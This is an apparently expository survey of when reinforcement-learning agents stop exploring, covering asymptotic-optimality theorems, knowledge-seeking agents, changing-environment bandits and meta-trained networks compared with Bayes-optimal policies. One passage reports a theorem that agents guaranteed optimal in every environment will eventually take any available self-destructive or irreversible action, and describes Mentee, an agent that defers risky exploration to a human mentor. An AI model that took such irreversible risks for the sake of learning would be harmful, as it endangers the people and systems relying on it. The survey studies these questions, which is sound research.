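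Lattimore and Hutter extended the requirement to general environments. At each step, they compare the discounted reward the agent can expect from its current position with what the best policy could get from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over its life so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

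Their Theorem 8 shows that if the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each run would reopen a gap between its value and the best possible. But in another computable environment, identical up to that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers this reward, and its value stays at least 0.25 below the best possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, a run of three steps is long enough for this argument.

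A weakly optimal agent can avoid the problem by making such runs less and less often without ever stopping. Lattimore and Hutter construct such an agent for constant discount factors, though no computer could run it. They also prove that no computable policy of the kind they consider can be weakly optimal, because for any such policy there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses.

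### Horizons that grow with age

Theorem 8 also shows that it matters whether an agent's horizon grows with age. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps until only a small share of the total discount weight remains. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, 99% of the weight always lies within the next 44 steps. If the weight of step t is instead proportional to 1/t², the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. At step 1,000, 99% of the remaining weight lies within about the next 99,000 steps.

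Lattimore and Hutter defend such horizons by arguing that people, too, generally become less short-sighted as they age. Their example gives step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)). The total weight from step t onwards is then 1/t, so half of it always falls at step 2t or later.

They prove that with these weights no policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. Finding a worthwhile reward may now require exploring from step t to step 2t. If the agent keeps exploring for this long, it spends a fixed share of its life doing so, and its average performance never approaches the best possible. If it stops, it fails in the environments that reward such long exploration. With a constant discount factor, the necessary runs of exploration do not get longer as the agent ages, so it can space them out until they take up almost none of its time.

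A growing horizon also changes what the simple Bayesian agent with the safe and risky actions should do. Suppose the agent uses Lattimore and Hutter's weights instead of the discount factor of 0.9, and the risky action fails at step 100, as before. From a little after step 200, trying it once more is better than never trying it again. If that attempt fails too, another becomes worthwhile a little after step 400, then another after step 800, and so on. The chance of success keeps falling, but so does the weight of one lost step relative to all the steps that remain.

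This agent never stops probing for good, although it maximises ordinary reward and places no value on information itself. But its probes become rare, with only about ten between step 100 and step 100,000, so someone who watched it for a few hundred steps could easily conclude that it had stopped.

### Agents that explore to gain information

Orseau and colleagues designed knowledge-seeking agents, whose only reward is information. In the version closest to a pure information drive, the reward is information gain, so the agent always prefers the actions from which it expects to learn most about its environment, but even this agent can run out of things to learn.

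Aslanides tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with walls and one hidden dispenser, which gave 100 points with probability 0.75 on each step the agent spent there. Each run lasted 200 steps. When the agent knew in advance that there was exactly one dispenser, finding it resolved all of the agent's uncertainty. No action then had any value to the agent, so it moved at random, and it visited 77.2% of the grid on average. With a wider prior, under which each square might hold a dispenser independently of the others, the agent kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser and visited 98.8%.

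The wider prior had a similar effect on an approximate version of AIXI, which sought reward. The agent sometimes found the dispenser and then left to look for others, which lowered its average reward.

Two other knowledge-seeking agents received reward for observations to which they had assigned a low probability. When Aslanides placed a source of random noise next to their starting position, they stayed there and watched it. Each new output was as improbable as the last, so they kept receiving reward. The agent that sought information gain ignored the noise because it revealed nothing about the environment. A drive towards information gain therefore ends once there is nothing left to learn, whereas a drive towards surprise can continue forever.

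These runs used approximate planning with a horizon of only six steps. In one comparison, the approximate AIXI earned less reward than the two agents that sought improbable observations, and Aslanides could not explain why. The experiments therefore illustrate the theory but are poor evidence of how exact versions of these agents would behave.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, normally maximises expected reward, but whenever the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, it behaves like a knowledge-seeking agent for one effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never permanently ignores an important uncertainty. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, and its bursts of exploration become less and less frequent. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, even in environments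 that involve chance.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, went further with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). At each step Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length. It follows each with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions. Its prior penalises long programs slightly more than AIXI's usual prior does. This makes its entropy finite, so the total probability of exploring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided its horizon does not keep growing.

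This does not contradict Theorem 8, because Lattimore and Hutter considered only deterministic policies, which always respond to the same history with the same action. At any moment such a policy either explores or does not, so it can bring its losses to zero only by giving up long runs of exploration entirely. Inq chooses at random whether to explore, so it can let the probability of exploring go to zero and still explore infinitely often. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t does so about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and the total grows without limit.

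That simple schedule would not be enough for Inq's guarantee, because the chance of three exploratory steps in a row would be about 1/t³, which shrinks so fast that such runs would eventually stop. Inq avoids this by making the probability of an expedition depend on how much the expedition could still reveal.

### Destruction or incapacity

Exploration that never fully stops is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under one assumption about the environment, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. They apply this result to the agent's own destruction.

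The No Heaven assumption is that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. If the agent tried some course of action only a finite number of times, there would be a computable environment, consistent with everything the agent has seen, in which one more try leads to maximal reward from then on. An agent that must succeed in every computable environment therefore tries every course of action infinitely often.

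If the agent keeps making attempts that each carry at least a fixed chance of destroying it, its chance of survival goes to zero. At a risk of 1% per attempt, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. It can avoid this only if such opportunities cease. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world that could do nothing to destroy itself would have lost most of its normal abilities. The term fits a chess program less well, because it can be unable to destroy itself without having lost any abilities.

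The proof for weakly optimal agents gives a slightly weaker result, in which the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. The same holds for BayesExp, Inq and the other asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even without the No Heaven assumption.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never find out, but he never tested the idea. An agent with these guarantees would have to test it to resolve its uncertainty.

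The theorem applies only to agents that succeed in every computable environment, which a Bayes-optimal agent with a constant discount factor does not do. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent might survive for a very long time before making the fatal attempt.

Mentee, a proposed safer agent, leaves exploration to a mentor such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. The probability of deferring goes to zero over time. If Mentee's horizon does not keep growing, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since Mentee may never discover something that the mentor would not try.

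### When answers go out of date

In the results so far, the agent tries to identify fixed rules, even if those rules describe a changing environment. If the relevant facts themselves keep changing at random, there is always new information to gather.

Return to the choice between a known arm that always pays 0.5 and an unknown arm that pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull. Suppose that the casino now resets the unknown arm before each step with probability h. After a reset, the arm is again good with probability p, regardless of what it was before. If the agent has just seen the arm fail, its belief that the arm is good k steps later is

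p(1 − (1 − h)ᵏ).

This starts at 0 and rises back towards p as a reset becomes more likely. A fixed arm with p = 0.2 holds only 0.72 bits of information. If h = 0.05, the resets create about 0.11 bits of new uncertainty per step, or about 114 bits over 1,000 steps.

Most of this information is not worth having. When the agent finds a good arm, it can stay until the arm fails. A good arm turns bad with probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 per step, so it lasts 25 steps on average and earns an extra 12.5. Whether or not the probe succeeds, the agent eventually loses 0.5 on the pull that shows the arm to be bad. With plenty of steps left, one probe is therefore better than none if the agent's belief that the arm is good is above 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. This belief is 0.037 four steps after a failure and 0.045 after five, so the comparison favours a new probe after about five steps.

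This is too early, however, because it leaves out the option of waiting for better odds. Finding the exact optimum for a given horizon requires dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. The calculation is simpler for an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, because the agent only has to choose how long to wait after each failure. With h = 0.05, the best choice is to probe on the 17th step. The table shows how the best choice changes with the reset probability, with p still at 0.2.

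| Reset probability per step | Average life of a good arm (steps) | Best step for the next probe after a failure | Average gain per step over the known arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 125 | 34th | 0.076 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 17th | 0.048 |
| 0.15 | 8.3 | 13th | 0.016 |
| 0.24 | 5.2 | 18th | 0.001 |
| Above 0.25 | Less than 5 | Never | None |

As the environment changes faster, the agent at first probes more often, because a bad arm is likely to become good sooner. But a good arm also lasts less time, so finding one is worth less. When the reset probability exceeds 0.25, even a belief of 0.2 is too low to justify a probe, and the agent stays with the known arm forever.

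Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, proves similar results for a decision-maker who buys information about a hidden fact that switches between two states. Each purchase has a fixed cost, plus a cost that depends on how much it reveals. Between purchases, the decision-maker's belief drifts exponentially back towards the long-run average, much as the belief in a failed arm recovers. In the long run, optimal learning either stops altogether or settles into a cycle in which the decision-maker buys information at regular intervals.

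The speed of change has two opposing effects in this model too. In symmetric problems, where swapping the two states makes no difference, the decision-maker waits a very long time between purchases when the fact hardly ever changes, and less time when it changes somewhat faster. Beyond a certain speed, information goes out of date too quickly to be worth its cost, and the decision-maker stops buying it. Between these extremes, the frequency of purchases can rise and fall several times as change speeds up.

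Barilla also finds "learning traps", in which greater initial uncertainty leads to less learning. Some decision-makers who start out sufficiently uncertain never buy any information, although they would have kept buying it forever if they had started out better informed.

*Persistence, patience and costly information acquisition* (Davies, 2026) models an agent that tracks a drifting number and can buy a measurement of it at every step, choosing how precise the measurement is. At each step, the number equals a share ρ of its previous value plus a random shock. If information is cheap enough, the agent eventually buys just enough at every step to keep its uncertainty at a constant target. If the price is too high, it may never buy any.

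Davies's formula for this price limit can isolate the effect of information going out of date. Suppose the shocks are scaled so that the number's long-run variance is always 1, and the agent's discount factor is 0.9. The limit is then 1.29 per unit of precision if half of each value carries over to the next step, and 3.69 if nine tenths carries over. The second limit is higher because today's measurement stays useful for longer. Greater patience also raises the limit, from 3.69 to 5.05 when the discount factor rises to 0.99.

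## Trained networks compared with exact solutions

On tasks small enough to solve exactly, researchers can check how close trained networks come to the optimal policy.

### What training should produce

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why training on many tasks should push a network with memory towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. For example, each training task could be a coin whose bias is hidden from the network, with all biases equally likely. The network predicts each toss from the ones before it. Among the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, the next toss is heads three times in five. A network that has seen those three tosses therefore does best on average if it gives heads a probability of 3/5.

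Bayes' rule gives the same answer, using the earlier formula for estimating a noisy slot machine's success rate. The network doesn't need to apply the rule, because the training examples already reflect it. Among sequences that share a history, the biases that make that history likely are more common.

Among all training episodes that share a history, the hidden tasks occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The average reward from continuing in a given way is therefore the expected reward under the posterior. So a policy that maximizes average reward over the training tasks is Bayes-optimal for that task distribution, and it stops probing when a Bayes-optimal agent would.

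This describes the best possible result of training, which real training may not reach. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches this result. The network may have too little memory, or training may settle on a worse policy. Some tasks are also much harder to learn than others. To predict coin flips, a network needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so many histories call for the same prediction. In the worst case, every history calls for a different response, and the number of responses to learn grows exponentially with episode length. The result is also not guaranteed for histories that never occurred in training, such as those longer than any training episode.

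### Two-armed bandits

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin. These involve no probing, because a prediction does not affect what the network sees next. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the network had to decide when to give up on the arm that looked worse. In two of these, each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0 with a hidden probability. In the other two, rewards varied around a hidden average. Every episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden values. The researchers trained ten recurrent networks for each task.

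They compared the bandit networks with a player that always pulled the arm with the highest Gittins index, which combines an arm's expected payout with the value of learning more about it. They could not compare the two players' actions directly, because several policies can be equally good. Before the first pull of two identical-looking arms, for instance, either choice is optimal. They compared total rewards instead:

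d = | (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ (rₜ^optimal − rₜ^network) |

K is the number of episodes, 500 in the main comparison, and the inner sum covers the steps of one episode. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers used the expected payout of each chosen arm rather than its actual payout.

By this measure the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the index player. The ten training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour. In the episodes that Mikulik and colleagues plot, the match also held for ten steps beyond the training length.

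A small difference in reward does not show that the networks stopped probing at the same step as the index player, because extra probing can lose very little reward. In one task, each arm's payout probability was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the two probabilities lie within 0.05 of each other in about one episode in ten. If a network alternated between the arms for all 20 steps of those episodes and played optimally in the others, its average total would fall by less than 0.03. Random play earns 10 on average, and always pulling the better arm earns 13.3. The difference in reward also does not show whether a network that loses reward has probed too much or too little.

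The index player is an imperfect benchmark because Gittins's proof assumes an endless future with discounted rewards, whereas these episodes end after 20 steps. On the last step, new information can't be used, so the best choice is the arm with the higher expected payout, but the standard index still adds a bonus for learning. The index is therefore least reliable near the end of an episode, when an agent should stop exploring because too little time remains to use what it learns.

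### Comparing internal states

A network could earn nearly optimal reward without tracking the posterior. To find out what the networks remembered, Mikulik and colleagues tested whether the networks and the optimal agent could each simulate the other.

In the bandits that pay 1 or 0, the optimal agent needs to remember only four numbers, the counts of successes and failures for each arm. The internal state of the network trained on these bandits has 512 numbers. The researchers trained a second, smaller network to convert the bandit network's state after some history into the optimal agent's state after the same history. The optimal agent then acted from this converted state. If its output matches the bandit network's, the optimal agent can simulate the bandit network.

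This worked well on all the tasks. In the other direction, from the optimal agent's state to the network's, the outputs often matched less closely. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads produce the same counts, but they may leave a network in two different states, and no translation can turn one set of counts into both. Training doesn't penalise storing this extra information. The method may also contribute to the mismatch, because it sets only a few dimensions of the network's state and leaves the others at their average values.

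Similar states alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers could often translate the states of untrained networks about as accurately. A large random network gives almost every history its own state, so it preserves the information even without training. The match in outputs is better evidence that the trained networks use this information as an optimal agent would. But a network that retains the order of events could respond differently to an early failure than to a late one, whereas the optimal agent's decision to stop depends only on the counts and the number of steps left.

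### The search for a hidden goal

The grid from the background section makes it easier to see when probing stops. The network that Zintgraf and colleagues trained has one part that summarises the history as a belief about the task, and another that selects moves based on this belief and the agent's position. During training, a third part learns to predict the reward in every cell from the belief. These predictions show where the goal is likely to be, according to the belief.

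At the start, the network gives every permitted cell a similar chance of holding the goal. As the agent searches, the cells along its path drop out of the posterior one by one, and when it reaches the goal, the posterior collapses onto that cell. The variances in the network's summary fall almost to zero, and its averages settle on fixed values. The agent then stays on the goal and returns to it after each reset. In these tests, the agent always took the action its policy rated highest, so its search did not depend on random moves. Before the agent found the goal, however, the network generally gave the remaining cells slightly too high a probability.

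Zintgraf and colleagues compared average rewards over six episodes of 15 steps, using 20 training runs of their method. The upper limit was the reward of an agent that knew where the goal was. The Bayes-optimal agent matched this reward from the second episode, and the trained network did so from the third. The match in the second episode can only be approximate, because an agent cannot visit all of the more than 20 possible goal cells in 15 moves. In at least a quarter of grids, even the best search therefore has to continue after the first reset.

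A third agent used posterior sampling and needed six episodes to catch up. Posterior sampling, known as Thompson sampling when applied to bandits, draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true until the next draw. In the grid, the agent picks a possible goal cell, takes the shortest route there, and picks another if the goal isn't there. It wastes many steps crossing cells it has already searched.

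Posterior sampling stops exploring once the posterior settles on one task, but it ignores the remaining time. In the earlier example, a known arm pays 0.5 and an unknown arm has a 5% chance of being one that always pays 1. A posterior sampler that draws a new hypothesis at every step tries the unknown arm with probability 0.05 per step, however many steps remain. With nine steps left, the best policy is never to try the unknown arm, but the sampler has a 37% chance of trying it at least once. With 99 steps left, the best policy is to try it immediately, but the sampler takes about 20 steps on average to do so.

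The Bayes-optimal agent avoids both errors because it explores "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return within the horizon" (Zintgraf et al.). The grid is an easier test of this than the bandits because finding the goal removes all uncertainty at once.

In a second experiment, the goal lay somewhere on a semicircle and the agent could detect it only from nearby. The networks trained with three episodes per task and then ran for 30. The network with an explicit belief walked along the semicircle until it found the goal, and quickly returned there in later episodes. The simpler RL² network, which has no separate belief, also adapted fast but was less stable over the 30 episodes.

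### Transformers and posterior sampling

Ortega and colleagues point out that a network's training target determines which kind of exploration it learns. A network trained to maximise total reward should approach the Bayes-optimal policy, while one trained to imitate experts who already know the task should approach posterior sampling. Imitation should have this effect because, as with the coin, the share of training examples with the same history in which a particular arm is best equals the posterior probability that it is best.

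Researchers have used the second method to train transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a record of pulls and payouts from a bandit and learns to predict the best arm. In theory, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, it becomes an exact posterior sampler. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in practice.

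Chen and colleagues first changed the record in ways that should not matter. They sorted the pulls by payout, or replaced an arm's payouts with others that had the same total. A posterior sampler under the standard model of these bandits would give every arm the same probability as before. But in tests with 5,000 bandits each and records of up to 500 pulls, they found systematic changes in every case.

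For their other test, they built two versions of the transformer that also predict payouts, and had each generate possible continuations of a record. The probability a posterior sampler currently gives an arm must equal the average of the probabilities it would give that arm after such continuations. Skyrms places the same condition on genuine learning in his version of Good's theorem. One version of the transformer failed every test, and the other failed all but two.

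In bandits with normally distributed payouts, the second version nevertheless earned almost the same reward as Thompson sampling. Similar reward therefore does not show that a network performs the Bayesian calculation. This also applies to the reward comparison by Mikulik and colleagues, although they also have evidence from internal states. Chen and colleagues also redesigned the network so that it could not respond to the order of the pulls, which removed the effect of sorting but not the other failures.

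With 5,000 samples, these significance tests can detect even small deviations. They show that the networks are not exact posterior samplers, but not that the deviations would noticeably affect when a network stops probing.

Other transformers learn to copy a conventional learning algorithm. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that a transformer trained this way accurately reproduced the updates of two standard algorithms on 100 unseen tasks. Such a network should stop exploring when the algorithm it copies does, even if that algorithm's exploration is far from optimal.

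### A large task space without an exact solution

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned to explore in a far larger range of tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many of these have hidden rules that make certain objects vanish when they come close together, and others may appear in their place. The agent attempts each task in one or more trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory.

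In one unfamiliar task, the agent had to work out which objects to combine. With only one or two trials, it tried different combinations and reached either the solution or a dead end. Once it found the solution, it used later trials to collect the right objects and combine them more efficiently. With eight trials, it scored nearly as well in the last one as a copy trained further on the test tasks. Bauer and colleagues saw the same pattern in many other test tasks.

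The agent stopped searching for a working combination once it found one, but it kept improving how it carried out the solution. Some of this improvement may have come from further probes, such as trying a new route, and the rest may have come from using what the agent already knew. The published scores do not separate the two. There is also no exact solution to show whether the agent should have tried another combination in case it gave a higher reward.

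Agents trained with at most six trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials because they had not learned how to improve further, not because of satiation. Further improvement was possible, since agents trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory did much better in later trials.

The researchers also tested whether the agent could use information it had not gathered itself. In the first trial, the agent observed while a more highly trained agent controlled its body. In the remaining trials, it scored higher than it did without the demonstration but lower than the demonstrator, so it could use a solution it had not found itself, although imperfectly.

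### Why the exact tests remain small

Even with better methods, researchers still need small benchmarks. In *VariBASed*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) combine meta-learning with planning and test the result on a gridworld and on optimising an unknown function. They prove that an idealised version of their procedure converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, but its steps are usually too hard to compute exactly. They describe computing the Bayes-optimal agent as "hopelessly intractable".

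The need for an exact solution also limits which kinds of uncertainty researchers can study. The agents in these tests are unsure about the payout rates of two arms or the location of one goal. They cannot discover a third arm, build a better sensor or come across a new question while answering an old one. Long-lasting exploration is therefore unlikely to appear in these tasks, even if it would be optimal in a more open environment.

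The test tasks also come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a well-trained network starts with the correct prior. Mikulik and colleagues expect Bayes-optimal behaviour only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They note that either condition may fail in more complex tasks, and that the resulting errors need further study.

Even a network that meets both conditions is optimal only for its training distribution. Every training grid had exactly one goal, so finding it resolved the uncertainty, and searching further brought no extra reward. In a grid with a second goal that gave ten times the reward, the network would probably stay at the first.

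## Experiments that vary lifetime, uncertainty and repetition

Comparisons with exact solutions show how well a network explores under one set of conditions. To find out what determines when it stops exploring, researchers have to change those conditions one at a time. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) did this in *Learning Not to Learn*, using a bandit simple enough that they could calculate how many probes are worthwhile.

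### How many probes a bandit is worth

The bandit has a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0 and an uncertain arm whose rewards vary around a hidden mean. The mean is fixed within a task but varies across tasks, following a normal distribution centred on −1. The uncertain arm is therefore usually worse, and each probe of it earns 1 less than the safe arm on average.

Lange and Sprekeler varied the task spread σₚ, the reward noise σₗ and the lifetime T. The task spread is the standard deviation of the hidden means. The uncertain arm is the better one in 2% of tasks when the spread is 0.5, 16% when it is 1 and 31% when it is 2. The reward noise is the standard deviation of single payouts around the mean, and it determines how many pulls the agent needs to recognise a good arm. The lifetime is the number of pulls in a task.

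They considered plans in which the agent pulls the uncertain arm n times, estimates its mean, and then stays with whichever arm looks better for the other T − n pulls. Their appendix gives the wrong variance for the agent's estimate at a fixed hidden mean, which matters to anyone who reuses the calculation. It gives 1/(Pₚ + nPₗ), where Pₚ = 1/σₚ² and Pₗ = 1/σₗ², but this is the agent's remaining uncertainty about the mean. The correct variance is nPₗ/(Pₚ + nPₗ)². The error is largest for short explorations. With σₚ = σₗ = 1, the two formulas give 0.5 and 0.25 after one pull, but 0.091 and 0.083 after ten.

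With the correct variance, the average total reward of a plan with n probes is

V(n) = −n + (T − n) × [s φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s)], where s² = nσₚ⁴ / (nσₚ² + σₗ²).

φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions, and s measures how far n probes typically move the estimate away from −1. The bracketed term is the average reward per pull after the agent commits to an arm. An agent that never probes gets 0. The table shows the best plan for several conditions.

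| Task spread | Reward noise | Lifetime | Best number of probes | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 61.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 17 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 32.9 |

A longer lifetime always favours more probing here, but more noise can raise or lower the best number of probes. In a lifetime of 1,000 pulls, doubling the noise raises the number from 10 to 17, because the agent needs more evidence and has time to use it. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, the same change lowers the number from 2 to 0.

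With a spread of 1, a lifetime of 100 and noise of 1.55, two or three probes are worth about 0.01 and no probes are worth 0, but a single probe loses 0.32. If the noise rises slightly, the best number of probes drops to zero, skipping one. A single noisy payout seldom changes the agent's choice, like the single report in the earlier example, where a small amount of information had no value.

These plans fix the number of probes in advance, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would stop early after bad payouts and continue after good ones. With noise of 1.6 instead of 1.55, every fixed plan loses reward on average. But an agent gains about 0.7 on average if it pulls the uncertain arm once, pulls it again only if the first payout is above about 0.13 (which happens in 27% of tasks), and then commits to the arm with the better estimate. The true border therefore lies further out than in the published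 theory, and a network that matched the published border exactly would probe too little.

### Networks near the border

Lange and Sprekeler trained 400 recurrent RL² networks across a range of spreads, noise levels and lifetimes. Each network also received a clock reading at every step. The researchers then set the uncertain arm's mean to −1 in every test task and counted how often the network pulled it. This count measures exploration more directly than total reward does, because each pull lowers the expected reward.

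As the theory predicts, some trained networks explored and then committed to an arm, while others always chose the safe arm. Networks with longer lifetimes also explored under noisier conditions than those with shorter lifetimes, which matches the theory. The comparison relies on colour maps of the number of probes, so it supports this general pattern better than the exact position of the border between the two behaviours.

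A network that has learned never to probe leaves the uncertain arm untried even in tasks where that arm is better, so it collects no evidence that could reveal its mistake. Its internal activity settles into a single pattern, whereas the activity of a network that has learned to explore settles into one of two patterns, depending on which arm is better.

Near the border, chance in training could decide between these outcomes. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on the same tasks with a lifetime of 100, changing only the random starting conditions. Exploring was slightly better than not exploring, but some networks never pulled the uncertain arm, and the rest explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the border, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly.

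The calculation above suggests why. Training changes a network gradually, so a network that never probes may have to pass through behaviour that earns less before it reaches a better strategy. It can therefore get stuck at zero probes. Lange and Sprekeler warn against pooling trained networks because the average number of probes may describe neither group.

### Three goals and a longer search

The same researchers tested whether lifetime affects spatial search in a similar way. Their six-by-six grid held three goals. The smallest reward was always in the same place. A medium reward was in one of five places, and the largest was in one of 11 places along the far edges. These two locations changed between tasks but not within a task. Whenever the agent reached a goal, it collected the reward and returned to the start, so it could repeatedly use what it had learned.

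Networks trained with short lifetimes walked to the small reward again and again without searching. Networks trained with longer lifetimes looked for the medium reward, and those with the longest lifetimes searched the far edges for the largest one.

The networks that searched stopped searching once they had found the largest reward. Each then followed a fixed route to it that was shorter than the one it had taken while searching. Near the end of its lifetime, when it no longer had time to reach that goal again, it went to the small nearby goal instead.

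This sensitivity to time did not carry over well to unfamiliar lifetimes. Lange and Sprekeler tested the networks on lifetimes of 100 steps, regardless of each network's training lifetime. Networks trained on short lifetimes still went to the small reward, although they now had time to find and exploit a better one. In further tests with shorter and longer lifetimes, reward per step fell as the gap between the training and test lifetimes grew.

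A Bayes-optimal agent that learns it has more time recalculates how much exploration is worthwhile. In the bandit with spread and noise of 1, extending the lifetime from 100 pulls to 1,000 raises the best fixed number of probes from two to ten. A network trained only on lifetimes of 100 was never rewarded for making this adjustment. Its stopping point therefore partly reflects its training and may not change when it has more time. Conversely, a network trained on long lifetimes may, when given a short one, start a search that it has no time to benefit from.

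The clock could contribute to the problem. It runs from −1 to 1 over a lifetime, so in a longer test it must either run more slowly than in training or go beyond the values the network has seen. Each network trained on a single lifetime length, so these experiments don't show whether a network trained on many lengths, with a signal for the time remaining, would adjust correctly. Versions of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained with more trials per task kept improving for longer, which suggests a similar dependence on training.

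In some training methods, the designer sets the point at which exploration should stop. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between maximising total reward over the first k attempts and giving the agent k unscored attempts before the one that counts. In the second case, exploring does not reduce the agent's score until a fixed cut-off. An agent that explores until the cut-off and then collects reward has followed the designer's schedule, so its stopping is not evidence that it can judge when it has learned enough.

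### How repetition makes information useful

An agent can also use information for longer if the same task comes up repeatedly. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) varied how often tasks repeated while fine-tuning a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to choose actions in bandits and grids. The model received no bonus for exploring. A record of recent actions, observations and rewards in its input served as its memory.

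After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/n, so tasks lasted n episodes on average. Unlike with a fixed lifetime, the expected number of remaining episodes stays the same however long the task has lasted, so there is no approaching deadline that could make the agent stop exploring. The main experiments also discounted each successive episode by a factor of 0.9. Combined with the chance of a task change, this makes the total weight equivalent to about eight episodes when n is 30, about five when n is 10, and only the current episode when n is 1.

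Rentschler and Roberts scaled rewards so that random play scores 0 and always making the best choice scores 1. In a three-armed bandit, they compared the model with Thompson sampling and with a rule that usually picks the best-looking arm but sometimes picks a random one.

| Average episodes per task | Trained model, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Occasional random choices, bandit | Trained model, grid |
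|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.050 |

The score also depended on memory, though more memory did not always help. With tasks of 30 episodes on average, the model scored −0.052 in the bandit when it could see the last 32 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), 0.547 with 64, 0.792 with 256 and 0.704 with 1,024. In the grid, where each episode takes up more tokens, it scored about 0 with 64, 0.120 with 256 and 0.670 with 1,024.

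Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges from ordinary reward maximisation if tasks repeat and the agent can remember them. They had expected a third requirement, that training must connect an action to rewards in later episodes. To test this, they set the weight of later episodes to zero, so the model learned to predict and maximise only the current episode's reward. It performed about as well as before in the bandit, but in the grid it scored 0.408, compared with 0.670 when later episodes counted.

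Rentschler and Roberts propose "pseudo-Thompson sampling" as the explanation. The model's reward estimates vary with small details of its record, so an arm it has rarely tried will sometimes look best by chance. Choosing the arm with the highest estimate then resembles Thompson sampling. As evidence accumulates, the estimates vary less and exploration fades. If this explanation is right, the model takes no account of how many episodes remain. They acknowledge that the mechanism has no theoretical proof.

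### What reward reveals about exploration

Rentschler and Roberts measure exploration mainly by total reward, reasoning that an agent that explores will find better strategies. Thompson sampling's scores show the weakness of this measure. The algorithm follows the same rule however long tasks last, but its score drops from 0.614 to 0.092 as the average task shrinks from 30 episodes to three. Part of that drop must come from having less time to benefit from exploration, so the similar drop in the trained model's score is not evidence that it explored less.

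The problem is clearest in the shortest tasks. If each episode is a single pull, as the bandit set-up suggests, and the task changes after every episode, then all ways of choosing arms earn the same on average, so an agent that had stopped exploring and one that would never stop would both score about 0. The memory results are similarly ambiguous, because an agent with a very short memory may fail to explore, or may forget what it found and keep exploring the same arms.

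Agents can also earn similar rewards with very different amounts of exploration. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* compared 30 trained networks with 31 people on a four-armed bandit whose payouts drifted over 300 pulls. Both groups lost about the same amount of reward by choosing inferior arms, but the median network switched arms on 14.5% of pulls, compared with 31.5% for the median person.

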